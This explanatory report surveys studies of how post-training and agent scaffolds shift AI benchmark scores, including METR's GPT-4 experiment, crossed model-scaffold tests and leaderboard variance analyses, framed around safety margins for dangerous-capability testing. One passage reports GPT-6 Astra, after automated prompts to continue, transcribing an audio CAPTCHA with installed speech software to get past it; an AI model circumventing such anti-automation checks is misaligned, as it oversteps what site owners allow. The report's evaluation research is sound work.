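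Lifland and colleagues presented this as unfinished work and asked readers not to take the number too seriously. They also came to think that the compute-equivalent gain has "serious flaws", especially over long periods. They expected the gains on some tasks to have a ceiling, since no enhancement is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They advised running experiments and mostly tracking raw performance instead of converting it into an equivalent amount of computing.

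Researchers still haven't measured the trend well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an informal estimate from Anthropic that enhancements add a threefold gain each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) notes that Anthropic gave no reasoning for that figure. It also calls the estimates by Davidson and colleagues a rough calculation, and says there is too little public data on post-training to establish a reliable trend.

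### METR's experiment on GPT-4

METR ran experiments, as Davidson and colleagues had recommended, but measured success rates rather than calculating compute-equivalent gains. It wanted to know how large a safety margin testers should leave for later improvements, including those that someone might make to stolen weights.

The experiment used three versions of GPT-4: the base model, the first public release from March 2023 and the update from June 2023. METR left out the later GPT-4 Turbo because it probably came from a different base model, so any difference might not be due to post-training. It built four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

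- The basic scaffold had a short prompt and two tools, a command line and the programming language Python.
- The chat scaffold used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool requests.
- The third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning.
- The fourth also had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

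The last scaffold resembles verification, except that it selects single actions instead of finished answers.

METR tested these agents on 195 tasks in 12 families. Some tasks involved repairing a faulty server, building a small web service or copying a simple online game. But question answering and reasoning tasks, including 49 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, made up about 60% of the total weight. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that point.

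With the basic scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of tasks and the June 2023 release on 30%, a difference that METR puts at 26 percentage points before rounding. This was about the same as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both ran in the most complex scaffold. METR then improved the scaffold, which raised the June release's success rate from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

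The improvement wasn't statistically significant, but it could still have been large. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Assuming the two scores are independent, the true improvement could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. A 16-point gain would be more than half the starting score, so this experiment alone doesn't justify a small safety margin.

METR also tried two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain software. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. METR concluded that small differences in prompting or scaffolding can easily lower a score. But it had adapted both agents to its own test environment, so the original versions may have performed differently.

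METR gives several reasons why its estimates could be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty was likely to separate these agents, and it kept some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded at least once, both of which could exaggerate the differences. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so that model's 5% score is probably lower than a more careful tester would get. A higher base score would shrink the improvement credited to OpenAI.

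Other limitations could make the estimates too low. The tasks did not test dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have done less to improve those, so outsiders may find more to add there. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered a limited form of training. METR also left out some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. It expected "substantial headroom to remain".

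### Large gains from the developer, small ones from outsiders

The two studies agree more closely than their main results suggest. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much computing to train as GPT-3.5. METR found that OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the compute-equivalent gain from post-training would be about 10, within the range of 5 to 20. By the same arithmetic, the 8 points from METR's scaffold work correspond to a gain of about 10^(8/26), or 2, and 16 points would correspond to about 4.

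This conversion is crude. It uses only two models, which probably differed in more than the amount of computing used to train them. METR had also developed its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4, and this may have widened the difference between the generations and made the other gains look small by comparison. Still, the studies' estimates of how much a developer's post-training can add appear to be similar, while their estimates of how much others can add afterward appear to differ.

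Part of the explanation is that Davidson and colleagues counted the developer's own tuning as an enhancement. Their list includes InstructGPT, and by 2023 OpenAI had already applied similar training to the public version of GPT-4, so outsiders couldn't gain that improvement again. Anyone who obtains a base model can still make most of these additions, which is a reason to worry more about the theft or release of base models than one would infer from METR's 8 points.

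The designs also support different conclusions. The survey by Davidson and colleagues covered many techniques and models, so it is good evidence that large, cheap gains exist on some tasks. It can't show how much a technique would add to a model that has already had good post-training, because most of the comparisons started from weaker models. METR's agents all worked on the same tasks, and all its versions of GPT-4 came from one base model, which avoids most of the problems of comparing separate papers. But the experiment covered one team's techniques on one generation of models, and a better-funded or more inventive team might have added more.

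METR also tested the improvements in only one order. It ran the base model in the basic scaffold, then the tuned models, and only then improved the scaffold, so it never ran the base model in the more complex scaffolds. If those scaffolds would have helped the base model greatly, testing in a different order would have attributed more of the gain to the scaffold. If they would have been useless without tuning, the two improvements are complements. Testing every model in every scaffold could have distinguished these possibilities.

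Later in 2024, reasoning models showed that a developer could still add much to a model that had already had post-training. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the compute-equivalent gain at around 10 on mathematics and science benchmarks, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. For Anthropic's Claude models, about half of the gain came from the training and half from the longer reasoning it made possible. Epoch AI has strong doubts about the method, partly because it had to guess which earlier model each reasoning model came from. But the result fits METR's pattern, since the gain again came from the developer. However, developers now spend so much on post-training that the typical cost figure of under 1% no longer applies, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5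 to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

Later evidence on scaffolds is mixed. In METR's 2026 comparison, Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's default scaffolds, in line with its earlier result. But in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found a difference of up to 28 points between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA, which had made up a fifth of the weight in METR's test.

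## Experiments that keep the model and change the scaffold

METR's experiment on GPT-4 left out some pairings of model and scaffold. A crossed design, which runs each of several models in each of several scaffolds, can show how much scores vary with the model, the scaffold and particular pairings of the two. Several groups published such studies in 2026. Most found large scaffold effects, though METR, in a narrower comparison, found almost none.

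### Three similar models in three scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues tested their thesis on GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, chosen because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were within one point of each other. They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with roughly the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, and ran each model twice on every task in each scaffold, with at most 50 steps per attempt.

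- The minimal scaffold keeps the whole conversation in order, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call.
- The improved scaffold summarises older steps, brings back earlier ones that seem relevant, offers fewer tools and retries failed calls.
- The full scaffold adds a self-check after every step, a test for repeated actions, validation of the output and a way to return to an earlier state.

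The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

| | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's three scores have a mean of 58.17 and differ from it by −5.67, −1.67 and 7.33. The squares of these differences are 32.11, 2.78 and 53.78, so the variance is their average, 29.56.

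The variance across scaffolds averages 18.48 over the three models, and the variance across models averages 2.37 over the three scaffolds. The study's main result is the ratio of the two, 7.8. The contrast is smaller in percentage points because variances are squared. The corresponding standard deviations are 4.3 and 1.5 points, so scores varied a little less than three times as much across scaffolds as across models.

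Changing the scaffold also changed the ranking of the models. Three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds give nine comparisons, and the two models swapped places in six of them.

In the transcripts, a model in the minimal scaffold often reached a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or broke a test that had been passing. The full scaffold seems to have raised scores mostly by catching failed edits, test commands that ran no tests and patches that broke something else, early enough for the model to respond. It didn't always use more tokens. GPT-5.4 used about 10 million in the full scaffold and 19 million in the minimal one.

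### What the ratio of 7.8 depends on

The variance across models was low because Zhang and colleagues had chosen models of nearly equal strength, and they don't claim that the ratio is universal. If they had replaced Kimi K2.6 with a model that scored 15 points lower in every scaffold, the variance across scaffolds would have stayed the same. The average variance across models, however, would have risen from 2.37 to about 62, and the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to 0.3.

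A much larger experiment used models of unequal strength. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120b, each in two scaffolds, on scientific tasks such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown compounds. The researchers also used separate test questions to estimate each model's reasoning ability in each field. In a statistical model of success on the tasks, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%.

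This design favoured the model as strongly as the other favoured the scaffold, because the version of GPT-4o tested was more than a year older than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both scaffolds were simple loops. Each result applies only to the models and scaffolds tested, so neither can settle whether models or scaffolds matter more in general.

The ratio of 7.8 is also high partly because it includes the minimal scaffold, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately made bare. Few engineers would use a scaffold that never retries a failed call. Applying the same formula to only the other two scaffolds gives a ratio of about 3.3.

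Sampling error also limits these comparisons. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 58%, a single score has a standard error of about 5 points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model worked on the same tasks, but if two models get different results on 20 of them, the difference between their scores still has a standard error of about 4.5 points. No two models in the table differ by more than 5 points within a scaffold, so all of those differences could be due to chance. Scores changed by at most one point in a second run, but repeating the runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty much because both used the same 100 tasks. A different 100 might have favoured a different model.

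The six reversals are weak evidence for the same reason. If the three models were equal, chance alone would produce an average of 4.5 reversals out of nine. Two of the six depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold. The two models tied in the first run, and Kimi solved one more task in the second.

The scaffold gains are more convincing. Each model improved at both steps, by a total of 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the others. GLM-5.1's gain is almost certainly real, and the other two probably are. So the experiment is good evidence that scaffolds can matter more than the choice among similar models, though it doesn't reliably show which of these three models does best in which scaffold.

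### A pre-registered test on general questions

Starace published the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. The experiment used five models, three scaffolds and 139 GAIA questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and used the same model for all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a full plan before it could use any tools.

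A fault between Anthropic's service and its software library stopped many of the Claude models' attempts, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. Starace therefore reports the results both with those attempts counted as failures and with them excluded. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold.

| | Level 1, faulty attempts left out | Level 2, faulty attempts left out | Level 2, faulty attempts counted as failures |
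|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 is the difference between 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct, leaving out the faulty attempts. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap, but a fault in the provider's software isn't evidence about the scaffold. The attempts it stopped may have been on harder questions that needed more web pages, though, in which case leaving them out would inflate the planning scaffolds' scores. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points. A best-minus-worst gap can also never be negative, so chance alone will produce a gap of a few points, which may fully explain GPT-5.5's gaps.

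The effect of the scaffold differed between models by far more than chance would explain. Opus 4.7 gained more from the planning scaffolds than most of the other models did, which contradicts Starace's prediction that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold.

Two features of the experiment make it hard to say what produced the gains. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds both had the same search tool and text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The planning scaffolds gave similar results for Opus 4.7, so the difference in tools might explain much of the gap between them and ReAct. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, so a scaffold that makes a model write a plan may be replacing planning the model would normally do while reasoning.

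### Sixty-six pairings

The broadest of these experiments, *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and scaffolds that people actually use. It paired five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks and also ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in their developers' own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, for a total of 66 configurations. The results for these two models on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 show the largest reversal.

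| Tasks solved, out of 63 | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Developer's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |

Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, but GPT-6 Astra's 19-task lead in PI is too large for that. The gap between the two models changes by 24 tasks from one scaffold to the other, which is about three times the standard error of that change. Because this is the most extreme of many possible comparisons, the true change is probably smaller, but some pair effect is likely.

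Models did not reliably score highest in their own developer's scaffold. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score. More expensive runs did not reliably score higher either. GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in PI at $4.66 per task, and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task.

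Some pairings of model and scaffold were consistently good. Kimi K3 did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Li and colleagues built the openJiuwen agent themselves from an open framework, and on two of the benchmarks they added a display of the time remaining, which may have helped.

Their transcripts show how a design choice as small as a default time limit can decide a result. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image using the graphics program GIMP. Its script lacked the command that closes GIMP, so the program waited for input indefinitely. PI has no default time limit on commands, so Kimi received no further output, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with nothing to mark. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out what was wrong, checked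 the image and passed. The PI run is very weak evidence about whether Kimi can recover from an error, because Kimi never received an error message.

OpenHands had a different weakness, which was that it stops a run when a model repeats the same failing action. This happened 55 times. In 48 of those runs, Kimi kept sending an edit request without the text to be written. In one case, Kimi had already designed the fix, but OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. Kimi passed the same task with the same design in PI and openJiuwen.

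A scaffold can also change what a model will do. In the scaffolds PI, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there. openJiuwen automatically sent a message telling the model to continue. After the second such message, GPT-6 Astra installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA and got past it. A tester using only PI or DeepSeek Harness would have recorded a failure even though the model had the ability, which would be a serious mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities.

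### Why METR found no gain from Claude Code and Codex

METR reports many of its results as time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks. Readers had asked whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds were limiting the models' performance, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put much more work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex.

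In February 2026 METR compared scaffolds using the larger set of tasks introduced in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold then carries out the best one.

METR then used the bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating both time horizons for each sample. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex had a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe, METR's own scaffold, probably did slightly better, although that difference wasn't statistically significant either. Because Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off as it used more tokens, METR quadrupled its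 token budget to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

The result doesn't contradict the large scaffold effects elsewhere, because METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well. Even simple scaffolds can be surprisingly good. Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent's published scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the scores come from the developers and involve different models. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence because it tested one fixed model, GPT-5.4, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The model solved 69.7% with only a command line and 71.9% in Codex, a difference as small as METR's. In OpenCode, another widely used coding agent, it solved only 47.2%.

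METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each developer's scaffold with whichever of these seemed to work better for that developer's model. Its baseline therefore already included some of the effect of matching a scaffold to a model.

Claude Code and Codex were also at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively and METR's test was fully automated. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report offering to do further work, though there was no user to read it. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

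Li and colleagues' results agree with METR's on this point. The developer's own scaffold scored between 3.5 points higher and 7.9 points lower than the best alternative. The biggest losses came from scaffolds that suited the model badly, which can lower its score by tens of points. Switching between well-suited scaffolds usually changes the score little.

It is hard to predict which scaffold will suit a model. Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct on METR's tasks, but switching to Claude Code had raised its CORE-Bench score by 36 points. A tester with results from only one scaffold can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a bad match. METR's result covers only two models on software tasks, and the bootstrap percentages show which scaffold was ahead but not how large a difference the test could have missed. METR thought a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might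 do better in Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Even a gain somewhat short of a doubling would matter for a safety decision.

### Do scaffold gains shrink as models improve?

A strong model can plan and check its own work, so it might need less help from a scaffold. The evidence from very small models fits this. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models that run on a laptop. The smallest model tested, with about two billion weights, scored 0.82 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.27 in the best of three other scaffolds. In those other scaffolds it mostly gave up, and 53 of its 54 runs ended within two minutes although it had at least ninety. Across four models with up to 35 billion weights, Mingbird's average lead over the best alternative was smaller, at 0.26. These figures probably overstate Mingbird's advantage, because Wang and Huang designed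 both the scaffold and the comparison. When they switched off five of the six checks that stop a model from finishing too early, scores on new tasks fell by only 0.15.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the question more directly by running five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models, from weak to strong, in both mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. They used 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder. OpenCode raised the weakest Qwen model's score by about 6 points and the strongest's by 2.7. For DeepSeek, the gain was small for the weakest models, larger for the middle ones and only 0.6 points for the strongest, V4-Pro.

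The decline for Qwen is uncertain, because the lead shrank from 18 tasks to 8 and chance could produce a change of that size. But Hu and colleagues also found similar declines on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where the gain from OpenHands over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. So gains on repair tasks seem to have mostly shrunk.

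The results were the opposite on harder and less familiar work. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program and must write a new one that behaves the same way. Weaker models gained no more from the OpenCode scaffold than stronger ones did, and only the newest models gained consistently. OpenCode raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.1 to 52.5 on the full set of 200 tasks, although it had given that model almost no gain on repair tasks. The pattern was similar on GitTaskBench, where agents use existing projects to complete varied jobs.

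Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models so heavily on repair tasks that the models no longer need help with them. A simpler explanation may also account for much of the pattern. A scaffold helps most on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model, because it can't help with tasks far beyond the model's ability and isn't needed for easy ones. As models improve, the tasks in that middle range get harder.

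Starace's results for the three Claude models fit this explanation. With the faulty attempts left out, the scaffold gap at Level 1 falls from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps are 26, 22 and 28. The scaffold gave Opus, the strongest model, little help on the easier questions but still helped it substantially on the harder ones. The comparison covers only three models from one family, and the caveat about differences in tools still applies.

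If the explanation is right, the problem will probably persist. The dangerous tasks that matter most for a threshold are those the best current models complete only some of the time, and a better scaffold is most likely to change the result on those tasks.

Scaffolds also can't be ranked on a single scale from bad to good. Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested them on ProgramBench. Better file tools raised the strongest Qwen model's score by 4.6 points, and specialised sub-agents (separate model runs for jobs such as comparing the new program with the original) raised it by 5.9. Summarising older parts of the conversation lowered it by 4.9, probably because the summaries lost details that the model needed later. All three models that Zhang and colleagues tested did better with an improved scaffold that included the same kind of summarising, but their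 tasks were short repairs and the scaffold also included several other changes.

### Searching for better scaffolds automatically

People wrote most of the scaffolds described so far. Lin and colleagues had an agent do it. They started with GPT-5.4 and a scaffold whose only tool was a command line, and repeated a cycle on the 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks:

1. The agent attempts every task at least twice.
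2. A second agent, also running on GPT-5.4, reads the transcripts and reports why each attempt succeeded or failed.
3. A third agent edits the scaffold's files, including its instructions, tools and stored notes, and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break.
4. The next round of attempts tests those predictions, and the program undoes edits that didn't work.

Over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0% with no change to the model's weights. The finished scaffold scored about 5 points higher than Codex.

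Adding only the new stored notes to the original scaffold raised the score by 5.6 of the 7.3 points, adding only the new tools raised it by 3.3, and adding only the new instructions lowered it by 2.3. The third agent was much better at predicting which tasks an edit would fix than which it would break.

The 7.3-point gain probably overstates the improvement on new tasks, because Lin and colleagues searched for the scaffold and scored it on the same 89 tasks, then reported the best round. The scaffold also raised the scores of three models from other developers by 5 to 10 points, but on the same tasks, so it could still contain advice specific to them. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks were new, GPT-5.4's score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500.

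Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested the method more strictly. They used 45 tasks from an updated Terminal-Bench for the search and 10 to choose the best scaffold, and kept 34 for the final score. They also switched off a component that looked up outside material. Averaged over three models, the success rate on the 34 new tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a true gain of a few points, but there is no sign of a 7-point gain.

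They also tested whether the computing would have been better spent on repeated attempts. When agents could use the benchmark's tests, they solved 82.0% of tasks in the original scaffold by making five attempts and submitting any that passed. With one attempt, the automatically improved scaffold solved 69.7% and the original solved 67.6%. Most users don't have such tests. When the model had to choose among its own five attempts without them, it still solved 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for the improved scaffold.

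The results were very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games whose rules an agent must discover by playing. Wang and colleagues compared a fixed scaffold with one that the model could rewrite during the game, under the same limit of 2,000 actions. Rewriting raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. The models wrote themselves tools for comparing successive images and tracking where they had been. Wang and colleagues think the method suited the games because they are hard, differ from the models' training and give detailed feedback. But on Terminal-Bench, a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that the models can solve.

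A score measured at release therefore describes the weights together with the scaffolds that testers had tried. Outsiders can run a scaffold search like this one afterwards, in a day or two. The best current estimate is that it would improve performance little on familiar command-line work. It could help a great deal on new and difficult tasks with good feedback, including some forms of hacking, where an attacker can often see whether an attempt has worked.

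The usual objection to these searches, that they fit the scaffold to particular tasks, also matters less when the concern is misuse, because a scaffold that works on only one target may be all an attacker needs. Before releasing a model, developers could run such a search on their tests for dangerous capabilities and report separate scores for the tasks used in the search and for tasks they had held back. The score on the held-back tasks would estimate how well the new scaffold works in general, while the score on the search tasks would be closer to what an attacker could achieve after practising on a copy of the target.

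## Statistical studies of public leaderboards

Claude Opus 4.5's scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard differ by 36 points between Claude Code and CORE-Agent. In a third, general-purpose scaffold, it solved only 33% of the tasks, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. That is 44 points below its best score and no higher than the older GPT-4.1's score in the better of its two scaffolds.

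Crossed experiments can measure such differences, but they are expensive and each covers only a few models. Public leaderboards hold results from hundreds of runs, and in 2026 several groups used them to estimate how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. Most of the estimates attribute more of the score to the model, which seems to contradict the experiments in which the scaffold mattered more.

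The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project aimed to make such comparisons possible. Before it began, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for four or more of its models in the same scaffold. The project ran nine models on all nine benchmarks, except for a few combinations that cost too much, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. Scaffolds designed for a specific benchmark beat the project's general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On Online Mind2Web, a test of finding things on live websites, the better scaffold depended on the model, with Claude models doing better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models in SeeAct.

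### When a model appears in only one scaffold

Suppose model A appears only in scaffold X and solves 60% of tasks, while model B appears only in scaffold Y and solves 50%. The 10-point lead could come entirely from the model or entirely from the scaffold. A could even be the worse model, if X is sufficiently better than Y. No statistical method can distinguish these explanations. If someone then runs A in Y and gets 52%, 2 points of the lead come from the model and 8 from the scaffold, provided that X would have helped B as much as it helped A.

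*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) examined 166 usable runs from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, covering 111 models and 65 scaffolds. Most of the models (93) appear in only one scaffold, and most of the scaffolds (39) were used with only one model.

The records are also poor. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found a single usable model name for only 61 of 134 submissions, and the same model could appear as both "claude-sonnet-4" and "claude-4-sonnet". Bulut had to drop two runs because their task-by-task files contradicted their reported scores. One reported 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Including the two runs would have made the estimated variance of pair effects more than five times as large.

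The SWE-bench team keeps a separate list in which every model runs in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. This makes the models comparable, but the list can't show how much a different scaffold would change their scores.

### Treating agents as exam candidates

The leaderboard studies borrow their method from educational testing. Item response theory, which the designers of exams such as the SAT use, gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty. Here the candidates are agents and the questions are tasks. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

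P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one logit higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two logits higher. A logit is one unit of the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

To fit the model, a researcher makes a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and a 1 for success or a 0 for failure in each cell. A program then finds the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable under the formula. Agents that solve more tasks get higher abilities, and tasks that fewer agents solve get higher difficulties.

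Logits also work better than percentage points for scores near the top and bottom of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% is a gain of 0.20 logits, while going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75. If researchers added up effects in percentage points, a good model in a good scaffold could have a predicted score above 100%.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the model and one for the scaffold. This made it possible to combine data from four coding benchmarks, because individual models and scaffolds often appear on more than one leaderboard, even though the same pairing rarely does.

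Bulut added a third part for the pair:

log-odds that run a solves task j = μ_m + γ_s + δ_a − b_j

Here μ_m is the effect of the model, γ_s the effect of the scaffold, δ_a the remainder for that particular run, and b_j the difficulty of the task. Bulut assumes that the model, scaffold and pair effects each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the variance of each curve. Dividing each variance by the sum of the three gives the share of the differences in ability associated with models, scaffolds and pairs.

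### How the variance divides

| | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs only | 35 | 81% (54 to 93) | 14% (2 to 39) | 5% (2 to 14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82 to 93) | 8% (4 to 14) | 4% (2 to 6) |

Bulut doesn't trust the scaffold share in the first row. Where a model and a scaffold each appear only once, the data can't show how much each contributed, so the split depends largely on the assumed bell curves.

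For the second row, Bulut removed every run whose model was run with only one scaffold or whose scaffold was run with only one model, and repeated this until no such runs remained. That left ten models and ten scaffolds. The remaining runs allow real comparisons between models and between scaffolds, but so few that the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better data because more than half of its 55 models appear in several scaffolds, most agents attempted every task five times, and all submissions ran on the same evaluation harness. The intervals are much narrower, and the model's share is again above 80%.

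Scaffolds can have a substantial effect even when their share is small. The 14% for scaffolds in the second row corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.92 logits. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise an agent's chance of solving a task from 50% to 72%. On Terminal-Bench, where the scaffold's share is only 8%, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance from 50% to 62%. Models differ far more. A model one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance from 50% to 91% on the crossed SWE-bench runs and to 82% on Terminal-Bench.

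Bulut also tested whether a reference scaffold ranks models fairly. The Terminal-Bench team had run many models in a fixed scaffold called Terminus 2. Bulut excluded those runs, estimated each model's effect from the other scaffolds, and compared that estimate with the model's Terminus 2 result. The correlation over 25 models was 0.95. For models that differ this widely, a reference score and an average over scaffolds give nearly the same ranking.

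### Do the effects simply add?

Ge and colleagues concluded that model and scaffold abilities add together, with no extra effect from particular pairings. Their main evidence is a prediction test on agents whose model and scaffold had both appeared in the data, but never together. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had been given a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. The AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

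This evidence is weaker than it looks. A prediction that used only each task's average success rate, with no information about the agent, scored 0.852 and 0.839, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. A standard model that had already seen the agents' results scored 0.949 and 0.935, which leaves little room for pair effects to raise the score.

Liu and colleagues looked for pair effects directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of nine scaffolds it ran in. That range is 29.8 percentage points, while the top thirty entries on the leaderboard span only 8.8. Liu and colleagues then found nine cases in which two models had both run in the same two scaffolds. In six of them, the gap between the scaffolds differed significantly between the two models. For example, EPAM's agent solved more tasks than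 the scaffold Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fewer with GPT-4o, and the gap changed by about 75 tasks.

They also found that a purely additive formula explains 98.9% of the variance in the scores of 20 crossed pairs. This supports Ge and colleagues less than it seems to, because with ten scaffolds and seven models, the formula has 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 scores, and would explain about 79% of the variance even if the scores were random.

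The evidence for reversals is also uncertain, because some of what looks like a good or bad match between model and scaffold may be EPAM improving its agent. EPAM submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and the versions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The 116-task gap between the first and the last is larger than the 75-task swing. Liu and colleagues averaged the three results, and their significance tests account for chance in the choice of tasks but not for differences between repeated runs or versions.

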